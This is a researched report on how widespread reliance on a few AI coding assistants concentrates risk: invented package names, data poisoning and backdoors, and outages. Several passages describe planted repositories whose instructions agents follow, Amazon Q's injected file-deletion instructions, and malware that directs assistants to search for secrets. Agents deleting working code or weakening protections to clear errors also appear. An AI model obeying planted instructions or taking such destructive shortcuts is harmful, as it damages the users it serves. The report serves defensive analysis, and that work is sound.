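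Criminals have registered web addresses that models also invent. For *Phantom Squatting*, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked two small models for web addresses connected with 913 brands. The replies contained about 250,000 unregistered domains. Criminals later set up scam sites on several of them. One site, a fake copy of a postal service's marketplace, opened 23 days after the models first produced its address.

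The criminals may have thought of the addresses themselves, although Unit 42 presents this as proof that attackers exploit models' inventions. They registered one address, which imitated a bank's, 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. Scammers have long chosen names that sound like a real company's, and a list of 250,000 plausible names will contain some of their choices. Unit 42 is also part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such sites. Similarly, nothing shows that whoever uploaded the npm malware got its name from a model.

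### When an agent fetches the file itself

Agents can make the same kind of mistake with whole projects. A GitHub address includes the name of the project's owner, which users often don't know. When a user asks an agent to download a project by name, the agent has to work out the owner, and it often guesses wrong if the project is newer than the model's training data. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that different models tend to make the same wrong guesses, and that an attacker could claim some of the guessed addresses and leave instructions there for the agent.

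The researchers tested this on current products. Coding assistants, including Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, fetched the planted project and followed its instructions in 20% to 65% of attempts. When the researchers asked general-purpose agents to install a skill, the agents did so in 40% to 100% of attempts. The researchers told the companies before publishing.

These rates are high partly because the coding tests used a recent project that models often got wrong. A long-established project would probably be safer. But when a recent project suddenly becomes popular, many people ask for it in the same week. If models often make the same wrong guess, an attacker could capture many machines without needing a worm to find them. Spira and colleagues warn that this could create a botnet, a network of captured computers that one person controls.

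An agent that looks things up can still be misled if its source is wrong. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that researchers had checked documentation files that companies publish for AI agents and found that files on 120 domains referred to names nobody had registered. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes one of the researchers, Alon Hertz, as saying that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth". An error in such a file can mislead every agent that reads it, whichever model the agent runs on.

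### Checking that a package exists

The obvious defence is to have the assistant look up each package before recommending it. *PackMonitor* (2026) goes further and monitors package names as the model writes them, to prevent invented ones. This prevents the mistake as long as the list of real packages contains only trustworthy ones. But Spracklen and colleagues point out that once an attacker has registered an invented name, the package exists and passes the check. A safer list would leave out packages that are very new or have few users, though this would exclude some good new ones.

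Asking the model to check its own advice gives mixed results. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models directly whether a package was valid, three were right more than 75% of the time. But in one example from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), the user asked for help with a nonexistent package as if it were real, and 16 of 17 models went along with the request. In another, a model said that an invented package for cleaning up users' input came from Microsoft. Someone who gets the name of a nonexistent package from one assistant and asks a second how to use it may therefore receive confident instructions instead of a warning.

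### Planting material for models to learn from

Attackers could try to cause a model's mistakes, rather than wait for them, by planting harmful material in its training data. Researchers call this "data poisoning". Models learn from huge collections of public web pages, and anybody can publish a web page.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of documents to poison a large model as a small one. Many researchers had assumed that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The team trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each containing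 a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does.

With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise behaved normally. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

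This result makes poisoning look much more feasible, but producing gibberish is very different from giving bad security advice. Today's leading models are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters. Their makers also filter the training data, so an attacker could not be sure that all 250 documents would get through. In a related test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

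A backdoor is also hard to use against many people at once. If the trigger is a rare phrase, almost nobody will type it. If it is a common one, many users will see the odd behaviour and someone may report it. *Poison with Style* (2026) describes a way around this problem, which is to use a common Python formatting style as the trigger. Programmers who use that style would set off the backdoor without typing anything unusual, and would get code with a security flaw, which is much harder to notice than gibberish.

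Some attacks need no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) discusses one that replaces safe examples in the training data with flawed code that does the same job, while leaving the descriptions almost unchanged. The paper calls detecting such examples an open problem. These experiments took place in research settings, and none poisoned a widely used assistant's coding advice.

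### Scam addresses in real answers

The strongest evidence from deployed assistants concerns fraudulent web addresses. In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a program to buy cryptocurrency on a trading site that had no official programming interface. ChatGPT's code sent the private key of the user's wallet to a scam site, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running the code.

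*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case and cites investigators who found that the scammers had spread documentation for their fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and other sites. It is unclear whether they meant to influence AI models, because the pages would also deceive people who found them through a search engine.

To see how common the problem is, Chen and colleagues had models write ordinary-sounding programming requests based on known scam sites, then sent the requests to four models from 2024. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. For 1,377 of the requests, all four models produced such a program. When the researchers gave those requests to seven models released in 2025, the rate ranged from 12.9% to 47.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the lowest rates.

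Ordinary users do not face these rates, because the first set of requests started from scam sites and the second contained only requests that had already fooled four models. The results do show that the same planted pages can affect the advice of several companies' models, and that newer models were still affected. The 4.24% might be too low, since the study could count only addresses that security services recognised. The study also found 62 scam sites that a major list of such sites had missed.

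A search engine can drop a scam site from its results soon after someone reports it. A model that learned the address in training may keep recommending it until its maker retrains it or adds a filter. Chen and colleagues found that two common safeguards helped only a little, and they recommend checking every web address in generated code against lists of known scams. This check would have to run each time code is generated, because scammers can change addresses. The site in the ChatGPT case later reappeared at a slightly different one.

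### Compromised assistants and components

The most direct method is to tamper with the assistant's own software or with a component that many AI programs include. Attackers have done both since mid-2025, and these attacks have reached far more people than any known attack using an invented package.

| Incident | Reach | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Over 950,000 installations of the product | About a week | Amazon withdrew the version |
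| First npm worm, September 2025 | Over 500 packages | Several days | GitHub, which owns npm, removed the packages and blocked new copies |
| Second npm worm, November 2025 | Hundreds of packages and over 25,000 GitHub repositories | Several days | GitHub and the packages' owners removed the infected copies |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A package with about 3 million downloads a day | Hours | PyPI blocked downloads |

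The figures for Amazon Q and LiteLLM measure the products' popularity, so they are upper limits on the attacks' reach, not counts of victims.

Amazon Q is a coding assistant that programmers can add to their editor. In July 2025, someone used a badly protected credential to insert instructions into its public source code, directing the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon included these instructions in an official release. It said that an error in the attacker's code had kept it from running and that no customer had lost anything. The attack therefore failed mainly by luck, rather than because of a safeguard. It depended on many people using one assistant and allowing it to act on their computers, not on what the model would normally recommend.

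The npm worms, both named Shai-Hulud, spread through developers' accounts. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and keys. If it found the programmer's npm credentials, it added itself to the other packages that person maintained, and then infected their users. npm delivered the worm to people who chose to install the package, whereas Slammer had to search for machines at random. The worm relied on popular components and stolen accounts, and would have worked just as well if nobody had used AI.

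Attackers had already used assistants in a different way in August 2025, when they published infected versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The malware looked for AI assistants on the victim's computer and prompted them to search for passwords and other secrets. An assistant that can read all of a programmer's files is useful to an intruder even if its advice is sound.

LiteLLM lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole passwords and cloud keys. They had obtained the necessary credentials through an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. People noticed quickly because a mistake in the malware overloaded a programmer's computer. This was also an attack on a popular component, but it is relevant to anyone who wants to spread risk over several models,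 because organisations that used LiteLLM to avoid depending on one model supplier still depended on LiteLLM itself.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source packages, and that attackers were also starting to probe AI-based coding systems.

Concentrated advice caused none of the four incidents in the table, but it could make similar ones worse. Agents tend to choose the same packages for new projects, and they can install them without waiting for a person. If attackers tamper with a common default package, more people will install it during the hours before the registry reacts. An agent that chooses an older version would avoid the infected release, but older versions are more likely to have flaws that attackers already know about.

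## What happens when a widely used assistant goes offline or hands out a bad fix?

People often ask an assistant for help because something has already broken. When one fault affects many of them, they ask at about the same time and want a quick answer. The assistant may be offline just then, or it may recommend the wrong repair, which many people may carry out before anyone learns that it made things worse for others.

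### How often the main assistants fail

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, combined status pages, engineers' reports and other records into a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. It lists 303 faults at Anthropic and 175 at OpenAI that affected developers and lasted 1 to 24 hours. These faults total 838 hours at Anthropic and 887 at OpenAI, or a little over 5% of the period for each company. Most users would not have noticed all of them, because a fault may affect only one model or a small share of requests.

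The table lists some of the longer outages.

| Outage began | Services affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | ChatGPT, and other companies' programs that use OpenAI's models | over 15 hours |
| 16 February 2026 | Claude, Claude Code | about 3 hours |
| 25 March 2026 | Claude, Claude Code | 9 hours 10 minutes |
| 27 March 2026 | Claude, Claude Code | 9 hours 46 minutes |
| 23 July 2026 | ChatGPT, Codex | 6 hours 42 minutes |
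| 25 November 2026 | ChatGPT, Codex | 4 hours 24 minutes |

The June 2025 outage began when a routine automatic update disconnected many of the servers that run OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports that errors peaked at about 35% of ChatGPT requests. At that rate, someone who tried three times would have had a 96% chance of an answer if each attempt had failed independently. But retries add to the load, as OpenAI (2026) noted after a 20-minute fault in February 2026. According to OpenAI's (2025) live updates on the June outage, six hours passed between the first notice and the announcement that engineers had found the cause.

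One fault usually affects several of a company's products. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) describes a February outage that affected the chatbot, Claude Code and the API that other companies' programs use. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) lists both ChatGPT conversations and the web version of Codex as affected. Someone who pays for two products from the same company therefore has little protection against an outage.

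Switching to another model from the same maker sometimes helps. The two March outages, recorded in Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) and *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), mainly affected one model. On 27 March the smaller Sonnet 4.6 also had errors, but was working again almost five hours before the outage ended.

An outage can also look like the user's own mistake. On 2 June 2026, a configuration change at OpenAI overloaded an internal service that several products shared. OpenAI (2026) explains that Codex then rejected users' requests with the error code for sending too many, even though the users had not done so. A programmer who saw that message might have wasted time looking for a runaway process in their own software.

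### Do rival assistants fail at the same time?

If OpenAI's and Anthropic's faults were unrelated, they would have overlapped about 0.3% of the time, or roughly two hours a month. A second assistant from a different company would then be a good backup. The real overlap is probably larger, because the companies may rely on the same suppliers and may both be busiest during working hours.

Wu found that 27% of the faults with a stated cause came from a cloud supplier, more than from any other cause. But about 95% of the status reports gave no cause, so that share comes from a small and possibly unusual group of faults. The outage of 23 July 2026 is a clear example of a supplier fault. According to OpenAI (2026), an infrastructure provider's maintenance system removed network routes by mistake, and after the first recovery its automatic defences against attack started dropping traffic.

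The best evidence that rival assistants can fail together is the outage on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports that the outage affected ChatGPT and that Claude reportedly had problems too. Many people with accounts for both may have been unable to use either.

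Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions that doubled the size of a settings file. The company's systems sent the file to every machine in its network, where it exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that handles traffic. Most traffic recovered after about three hours, and the remaining services within six. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page happened to fail at the same time. Most customers also couldn't log in to the company's control panel, which would have made it harder for them to route their sites around the fault.

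Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 that took about 14 and a half hours to resolve fully. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how a timing error between two automatic programs erased the internet address of a database service on which many other AWS services depend. For almost three hours, customers could not open a support case because a faulty account system blocked legitimate users. Help can therefore disappear along with the service that needs repair. The summary names no AI assistant, so it doesn't show whether rival assistants failed together.

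### What developers do without an assistant

Italy's privacy regulator banned ChatGPT in spring 2023, making it unavailable there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian developers who belonged to an organisation were about 50% less likely to publish a software release in the first two business days of the ban. Their total activity on GitHub did not clearly change, and releases soon recovered.

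Other analyses of the ban disagree about the size of its effect. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compared Italian users with those in Austria, France and Spain, and found no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output. *Beyond Code* (2025) matched Italian developers with similar ones elsewhere, and found a significant fall in productivity that ended when ChatGPT returned. Losing access today could be more disruptive than it was in 2023, when far fewer developers relied on AI and those who did could get round the ban with software that hid their location.

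Wu's newer evidence comes from Ethereum, a public blockchain that records the release of new trading programs and the trades they make. The next table shows how many accounts released a new trading program around an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with the usual number.

| Day | Accounts releasing a program | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 67% of usual | 49% to 92% |
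| One day later | 82% | 57% to 117% |
| Two days later | 66% | 51% to 86% |
| Three days later | 123% | 90% to 169% |

Releases of new trading programs fell by about 15% over the four days. Existing programs kept trading at the normal rate, and the same group of accounts released other kinds of program about as often as usual. This suggests that the outages interrupted people who were writing trading software, rather than slowing everything on the network.

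The result depends on which outages Wu counts. In an hour-by-hour analysis, the number of new trading programs fell by about a third during OpenAI's outages, but there was no clear fall when Wu included outages at all 17 model makers. Wu also can't observe which account owners use AI.

Much of the lost work seems to have been postponed, although the rise on the third day could be due to chance. A trader can usually release a program a few days late, but a clinic whose booking system has failed can't wait that long. None of these studies covers emergency repairs.

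### Do people lose the ability to repair things themselves?

Delays during an outage don't prove that people have lost their skills, because someone who could do a job unaided may prefer to wait. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the experience more closely by asking ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days, keep a diary and then give an interview.

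Participants postponed or abandoned tasks, and found that ordinary web searches took more work than they expected. All ten said that using the models had held back their skills. The group's only professional developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug" and blamed his habit of copying and pasting code without fully understanding the context. But some participants asked other people for help and found them more useful than a model.

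This is weak evidence of lost skill. The researchers chose people who already depended on language models, had no comparison group and did not test anybody's ability. The participants also described their own decline, which people may judge badly.

Wu cites contrary evidence from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. Customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept working faster even when it went down, apparently because they had learned its methods. Both findings could be right, since people may learn from a suggested repair when they read it and understand why it works, but not when they just paste it in.

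None of these studies ran a direct test, in which one group would use assistants for some months, a similar group would work without them, and both would then repair the same faults unaided.

### When an assistant's answers get worse for everyone

An outage is easier to notice than a fault that makes answers worse. In September 2025 Anthropic described three infrastructure faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers during August and early September. One sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests when it began on 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic.

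The share of people exposed was higher than those percentages, because each person sends many requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic had trouble telling early complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late August, about three weeks after the fault began.

Obvious changes in an assistant get attention sooner than subtle ones. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a ChatGPT update within days, after users noticed that the assistant had become excessively flattering. A slight drop in the reliability of its repair instructions would be much harder to spot, especially if each user saw only one or two of them.

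These cases differ from those in which a model has had a flaw since its release. A developer may test an assistant's advice in July and find it good, then get worse advice in August from a product with the same name. Testing an assistant only once, before adopting it, can't protect a company against such a change.

### How good is the repair advice?

Agents that act on a computer can turn a small problem into a large one. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 incidents reported on GitHub and rated 326 of them, about 60%, high or critical in severity. In one eight-hour session, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that did not work. The paper concludes that the danger grows with the agent's freedom to change its surroundings.

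People are more likely to report a disaster than a successful repair, and nobody knows how many successful sessions there were for each bad one, so the 60% is not the chance that a repair goes wrong.

Controlled tests of code repair give mixed results. In the cross-model review experiment described earlier, Claude's reviews of Codex's programs did more good than harm, but Codex's reviews of Claude's programs did more harm than good, perhaps because Claude's programs had fewer faults to find.

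A fix can also work and still do harm, as when agents in Deng and colleagues' sample cleared an error by weakening a protection. Someone in a hurry to restore a service has little reason to look further once the error message disappears. If many people get the same error and the same advice, a single incident could leave the same weakness in all their systems.

These results concern program code, which an agent can usually read and often test. They may not apply well to advice about a computer that won't start, because the assistant often has only the owner's description.

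### A faulty update and two assistants

Suppose a faulty update stops computers at the 1,000 firms from starting, much as CrowdStrike's did in 2024, and the supplier takes an hour to publish a correct repair. The owners ask for help on their phones at a steady rate over four hours, 600 of them from one assistant and 400 from another. Each assistant gives all its users the same advice, and half of those users follow it. Each assistant's advice has a 10% chance of being harmful, for example by telling owners to reset the machine, which erases files they have not backed up.

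Suppose the owners instead search the web and find many independent pages, 20% of which give harmful advice. Half of these owners also follow what they read.

| Source of advice | Average number of firms harmed | Chance of 200 or more | Chance of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many unrelated web pages | 100 | almost none | almost none |
| Two assistants with unrelated mistakes | 50 | 19% | 1% |
| Two assistants with the same mistakes | 50 | 10% | 10% |
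| Two assistants with unrelated mistakes, both corrected after an hour | about 13 | none | none |

All these figures are invented. In this example, the assistants halve the average harm, and if their mistakes are unrelated, there is an 81% chance that nobody is harmed. But the assistants also make it possible for half the firms to lose files on the same morning, which is practically impossible with the unrelated web pages.

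The difference between web searches and assistants is smaller than the table shows. Web searches lead to less varied advice, because many people click on the same top result or read the same AI summary above it. Assistants' answers vary more, because owners describe the problem differently and may have different machines. An assistant that asks a few questions first could give better advice than a general web page.

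The outcome depends heavily on whether the assistants can access the supplier's notice. A model that relies only on its training has no information about an update released that morning, and might keep giving the wrong advice for all four hours. One that searches the web can find the notice soon after it appears. Before then, both assistants may find and repeat the same early guess from a forum, in which case they would no longer be independent sources.

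Providers can **correct an assistant's answers centrally**, which is an advantage over web search, where the search engine can only move a bad page down its results or remove it. But the provider first has to learn that the advice is wrong. Failed requests are easy to count, yet in the July 2026 outage OpenAI's engineers still needed about an hour to start moving traffic away from the affected region. A harmful repair may be harder to detect, because it may look like an ordinary finished conversation and a user who lost files may never return to complain.

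A correction can also be undone. On 25 July 2026 OpenAI removed a faulty configuration after 51 minutes, but an automatic system reinstalled it about an hour and a half later. OpenAI (2026) explains that a separate bug had kept engineers' block on the configuration from working. That fault interrupted the service rather than changing its answers, but a bad answer could return in a similar way if a later update removed its correction.

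Correcting bad advice doesn't restore files it has already erased, so the order of the advice matters too. An assistant that first suggests a backup, or a trial on one machine, limits the damage even when its diagnosis is wrong. An agent with access to all of a firm's computers could repair them much faster than a technician who visits each desk, but it could also repeat a harmful step on every computer before anyone checked the first.

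A sudden rush of questions alone probably wouldn't overload the assistants. Wu found that 19% of the faults with a stated cause came from too little capacity. But even if someone had asked ChatGPT about each of the 8.5 million machines that CrowdStrike's update crashed, they would have been less than 1% of its current users. A faulty update would be more serious if it also disabled a company that both assistants depend on, as Cloudflare's settings file may have done. The owners would then lose their computers and both assistants at once, and would have to rely on other people or on saved instructions.

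## Is the remedy more variety or a better-guarded shared source?

Suppose a planner can choose how the 1,000 firms get their technical advice. If they use varied sources, 2% of them have a serious failure each year, and the failures are independent. If they all use one shared source, 1% fail, but the correlation between any two firms' failures is 0.1. By the earlier formula, varied advice leads to an average of 20 failures a year, with a standard deviation of about 4, while shared advice leads to an average of 10, with a standard deviation of about 32.

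If harm depends only on the total number of failures over many years, the planner should choose the shared source, because it halves that number. The choice is harder if failures do more harm when they happen together. One simple assumption is that harm grows with the square of the number of failures in a year, so twice as many failures do four times as much harm. Average yearly harm is then proportional to the variance of the yearly number of failures plus the square of its average.

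| Source of advice | Risk per firm | Correlation (r) | Average failures | Standard deviation | Average harm (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied, independent flaws | 2% | 0 | 20 | 4 | 420 |
| Varied, some flaws in common | 2% | 0.035 | 20 | 27 | 1,105 |
| Shared | 1% | 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 1,099 |
| Shared, better guarded | 0.4% | 0.1 | 4 | 20 | 418 |

On this assumption, advice from varied, independent sources does less than half as much harm as advice from the shared source. But that advantage would disappear if the varied sources had a correlation of only 0.035, or if better guarding cut the shared source's risk to 0.4%.

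Real harm probably grows faster than the number of failures but more slowly than the square of that number. If harm is a mixture of a linear and a squared term, the varied and shared sources do equal harm when 100 failures in one year are about 2.4 times as harmful as 100 failures in separate years. A planner who expects a higher ratio should prefer variety. The ratio may be well below 2.4 for firms that sell unrelated products, but it could easily be higher for hospitals that take each other's emergency patients.

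### Why firms might all choose the shared source

A firm's own risk falls from 2% to 1% when it switches to the shared source. The correlation describes pairs of firms, so it doesn't affect a firm's decision to switch. Every firm may therefore switch even when a planner would prefer variety.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a similar conflict can arise in hiring. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant who is still available. The proof has five steps:

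1. Suppose that the algorithm is only as accurate as the evaluators, and that the firm that hires first has used it. If the other firm uses it too, it gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it gets a first choice whenever the two rankings disagree about the top applicant. On average that is better, so it should use its evaluator.
2. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, this advantage shrinks. At some point a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either method.
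3. At that point, a firm in a pair that both use the algorithm does exactly as well as a firm that uses an evaluator against a rival with the algorithm.
4. A firm that uses an evaluator does better if its rival also uses one, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best applicant behind. Two firms with evaluators therefore do better than two firms with the algorithm.
5. If the algorithm is then made very slightly more accurate, each firm gains by using it whatever the other does, but both would still be better off if neither used it.

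The next table applies the model to three applicants, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The evaluators rank the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. Each entry is the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses an evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an evaluator | 1.242 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

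In both columns the firm does better with the algorithm. But when both firms use it, each gets 1.236 instead of the 1.242 it would get if both used evaluators.

That loss is only about half a percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4%, and a three-firm case where the loss is smaller than in the table. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, both firms gain from sharing it. With some patterns of error, sharing causes no loss.

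*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026), a later paper by a different Kleinberg, is also fairly reassuring. It proves that firms choosing for themselves achieve at least half of the best possible total value, however many firms and sources there are. The proof assumes that no applicant has negative value and that each source is more likely to rank two applicants correctly than incorrectly. If sources can be systematically wrong, the loss has no limit.

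The incentive to adopt the shared source carries over to technical advice, but the cause of the loss mostly doesn't. In hiring, the second firm suffers because the first has already taken the best applicant. But a thousand firms can share a good login library without using it up. Any loss must come from something else, such as attackers putting more effort into a flaw that many sites share, or a long queue for repairs. The independence of the human evaluators also carries over poorly, since programmers were already copying the same answers before AI.

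The guarantee of half the best total depends on firms competing for applicants, so it doesn't apply to security. But its exception for systematic errors is relevant, because a model that leaves out a lockout by default is systematically wrong.

### Where one correction can reach everyone

A model's maker can correct a bad default by training the model differently or by adding an instruction to every request. Later users get the better answer even if they have never heard of a lockout. In the test by Singh and colleagues, most setups added the lockout when the request included official guidelines, but the owner of a small shop is unlikely to include any. If the advice came from hundreds of separate sources, somebody would have to correct each one.

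Some corrections may be fairly easy because the model already has the knowledge it needs. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that models can recognise a relevant security principle and still fail to apply it in their code.

Sometimes it is better to make the correction in a library than in a model, because a library can protect people whichever assistant they use. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 119 short programming tasks that did not mention security. They ran each program twice, once to see if it worked and once with an input designed to attack it.

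One weakness concerned login tokens, the signed messages that prove a visitor has logged in. More than 70% of the working programs written in Go and C were vulnerable, mostly because they did not require one particular signing method. Only 4% of those in Python were vulnerable, because the usual Python library requires the programmer to name the method before it will read a token.

On a task that involved loading a settings file, 80% of the working Python programs were vulnerable, compared with none in JavaScript, whose library loads such files safely by default. The Python request had suggested an unsafe loader, and most of the models used it.

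Some weakness classes had only one or two tasks, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But Ong and Vikati also found that a web application's framework affected its security more than the choice between Claude Code and Codex. These two findings are the best evidence for guarding a shared source, and in both cases that source is a library or framework rather than a model.

### Do newer models write safer code?

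Guarding the model itself is worthwhile only if makers improve its security. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared three successive generations of models from each of seven makers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Every maker's newest large model wrote working, secure code more often than its oldest one did. For Google's larger models, the share of such code rose from about 38% to 66%.

Security did not always improve as fast as general ability. The share of programs from OpenAI's models that worked but were insecure fell from 30% to 13%, while the share from Google's stayed near 30% because its newer models also completed many more tasks. The test was public before most of the models came out, so some models' training data may have included its tasks.

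New versions also brought back old mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, was less secure than its predecessor on most of the 16 worst weakness classes. On one task, the newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek replaced a plain text search with a more flexible method that an attacker can use to tie up the computer. Users of all three would have received the flaw when they upgraded.

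Almost every model of every generation also failed to clean text before writing it to a log. In the experiments by Ganesh and colleagues, this was one of the flaws that became more common during review. The fix is a single step, removing line breaks from the text. A small correction by each maker would therefore help with such a flaw, whereas changing suppliers would not.

Veracode, which sells security testing, found much less progress. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that models passed 56% of its security tests on average, almost the same as a year earlier. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives average pass rates of 83% for preventing a common attack on databases but only 12% for writing to logs safely.

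The two results are less contradictory than they look. Veracode averages over all the models it tests, so weak new models can offset progress by the established makers in the average. It also scans the code instead of attacking it, and tests the models without the instructions and tools that a coding agent adds. Its averages probably cover different groups of models, because coding models scored 51% and general-purpose models 52%, both below the overall 56%.

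Agents do worse on tasks from real projects. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) uses 200 tasks drawn from 108 Python projects and designed around many classes of security weakness. The table shows results for Claude Code with successive Anthropic models.

| Model | Result works | Result works and is secure | Secure share of working results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
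| Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |

The secure share hardly changed until Opus 4.7, and then fell slightly. The product around the model also mattered, since Opus 4.8 scored 20.7% in Cursor. Uvik, a software company, reports a later top score of 29.0%, for Cursor with Claude Fable 5. Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents. Its tasks are harder than most everyday requests, so the scores don't mean that 71% of ordinary programs are insecure.

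Makers are therefore improving the shared source, but slowly and unevenly. These improvements don't repair code already online. Suppose a maker corrects its model after 240 firms have put the flawed login page on their websites. If the firms replace a quarter of the remaining pages each year, 101 will still be in use three years later.

Owners are slow to patch flaws even when a supplier gives them a finished fix. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were already known to be using. The owners of the login pages would get neither a fix nor a warning.

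### Can models be made to fail differently?

Variety limits how many people a flaw affects, even before anyone has found the flaw. A firm can get some variety by having one model write its code and another review it, although mixed teams of models have still shared some blind spots. A reviewing model given a specific list of checks might do better than one simply asked to look for problems, because models often fail to apply principles that they can state.

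Variety can also mean using worse models. On Veracode's tests, the weakest current model failed 50% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 failed 32%. If half of GPT-5.5's users switched to the weakest model, the average failure rate would rise to 41%. Both models might still make the same mistakes when writing to logs, where the average model almost always fails.

Developers could instead train models so that their mistakes differ. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study how well this can work when all the models learn from the same data. For models that answer yes or no, they calculate the chance that all *k* are wrong about a particular case. If each is wrong with probability *q* and learned from separate data, that chance is *q*ᵏ. For three models that are each wrong 5% of the time, it is 1 in 8,000.

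When the models share their data, the result depends on the cause of the mistakes. Some come from random choices made during training, and training again with a new random seed may avoid them. The paper proves that this works if the training method is stable, which means that with the same seed it usually gives the same answer even when the data sample changes. Let ρ be the chance that the answer differs. Then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of data samples, the chance that all the models are wrong is at most

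(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With *q* at 5% and ρ at 1 in 10,000, this is about 1 in 750 for three models. That is much worse than with separate data but far better than the 1 in 20 for a single model.

Other mistakes come from gaps in the data, and retraining on the same data can't fix those. Suppose one example in 10,000 covers a particular security problem. A random sample of 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of including none, and every model trained on that sample will have the same gap. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data.

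Cohen and colleagues suggest dividing the data so that each model learns from a different part. Each model may then be less accurate, but the models are less likely to fail together. They show that, in one setting, two models trained on separate halves of the data have a better guarantee against joint failure than a single model trained on everything.

These are theorems about simple classifiers, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for coding assistants. But they suggest that having many suppliers will help less than it seems if the suppliers all train on the same public web pages. For example, if most online tutorials leave out the lockout, training another model on them with a new random seed won't fix the omission.

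### What changes when AI looks for the flaws

AI systems that find security flaws could make it easy to attack many different systems, which would weaken the case for variety. They could also make it easy to find and fix flaws in shared software, which would strengthen the case for a better-guarded shared source. Both were happening in 2026.

At the end of August, one attacker used hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut, a program that manages printers in many schools and offices. The security company GreyNoise identified 395 victim organisations in 48 countries. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article published by the investment firm a16z, reports that the agents wrote attacks for two flaws announced four days earlier and broke into the first victim within four hours. At one point, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The agents used a freely downloadable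 model from DeepSeek, so limits on access to the leading companies' models would not have stopped them.

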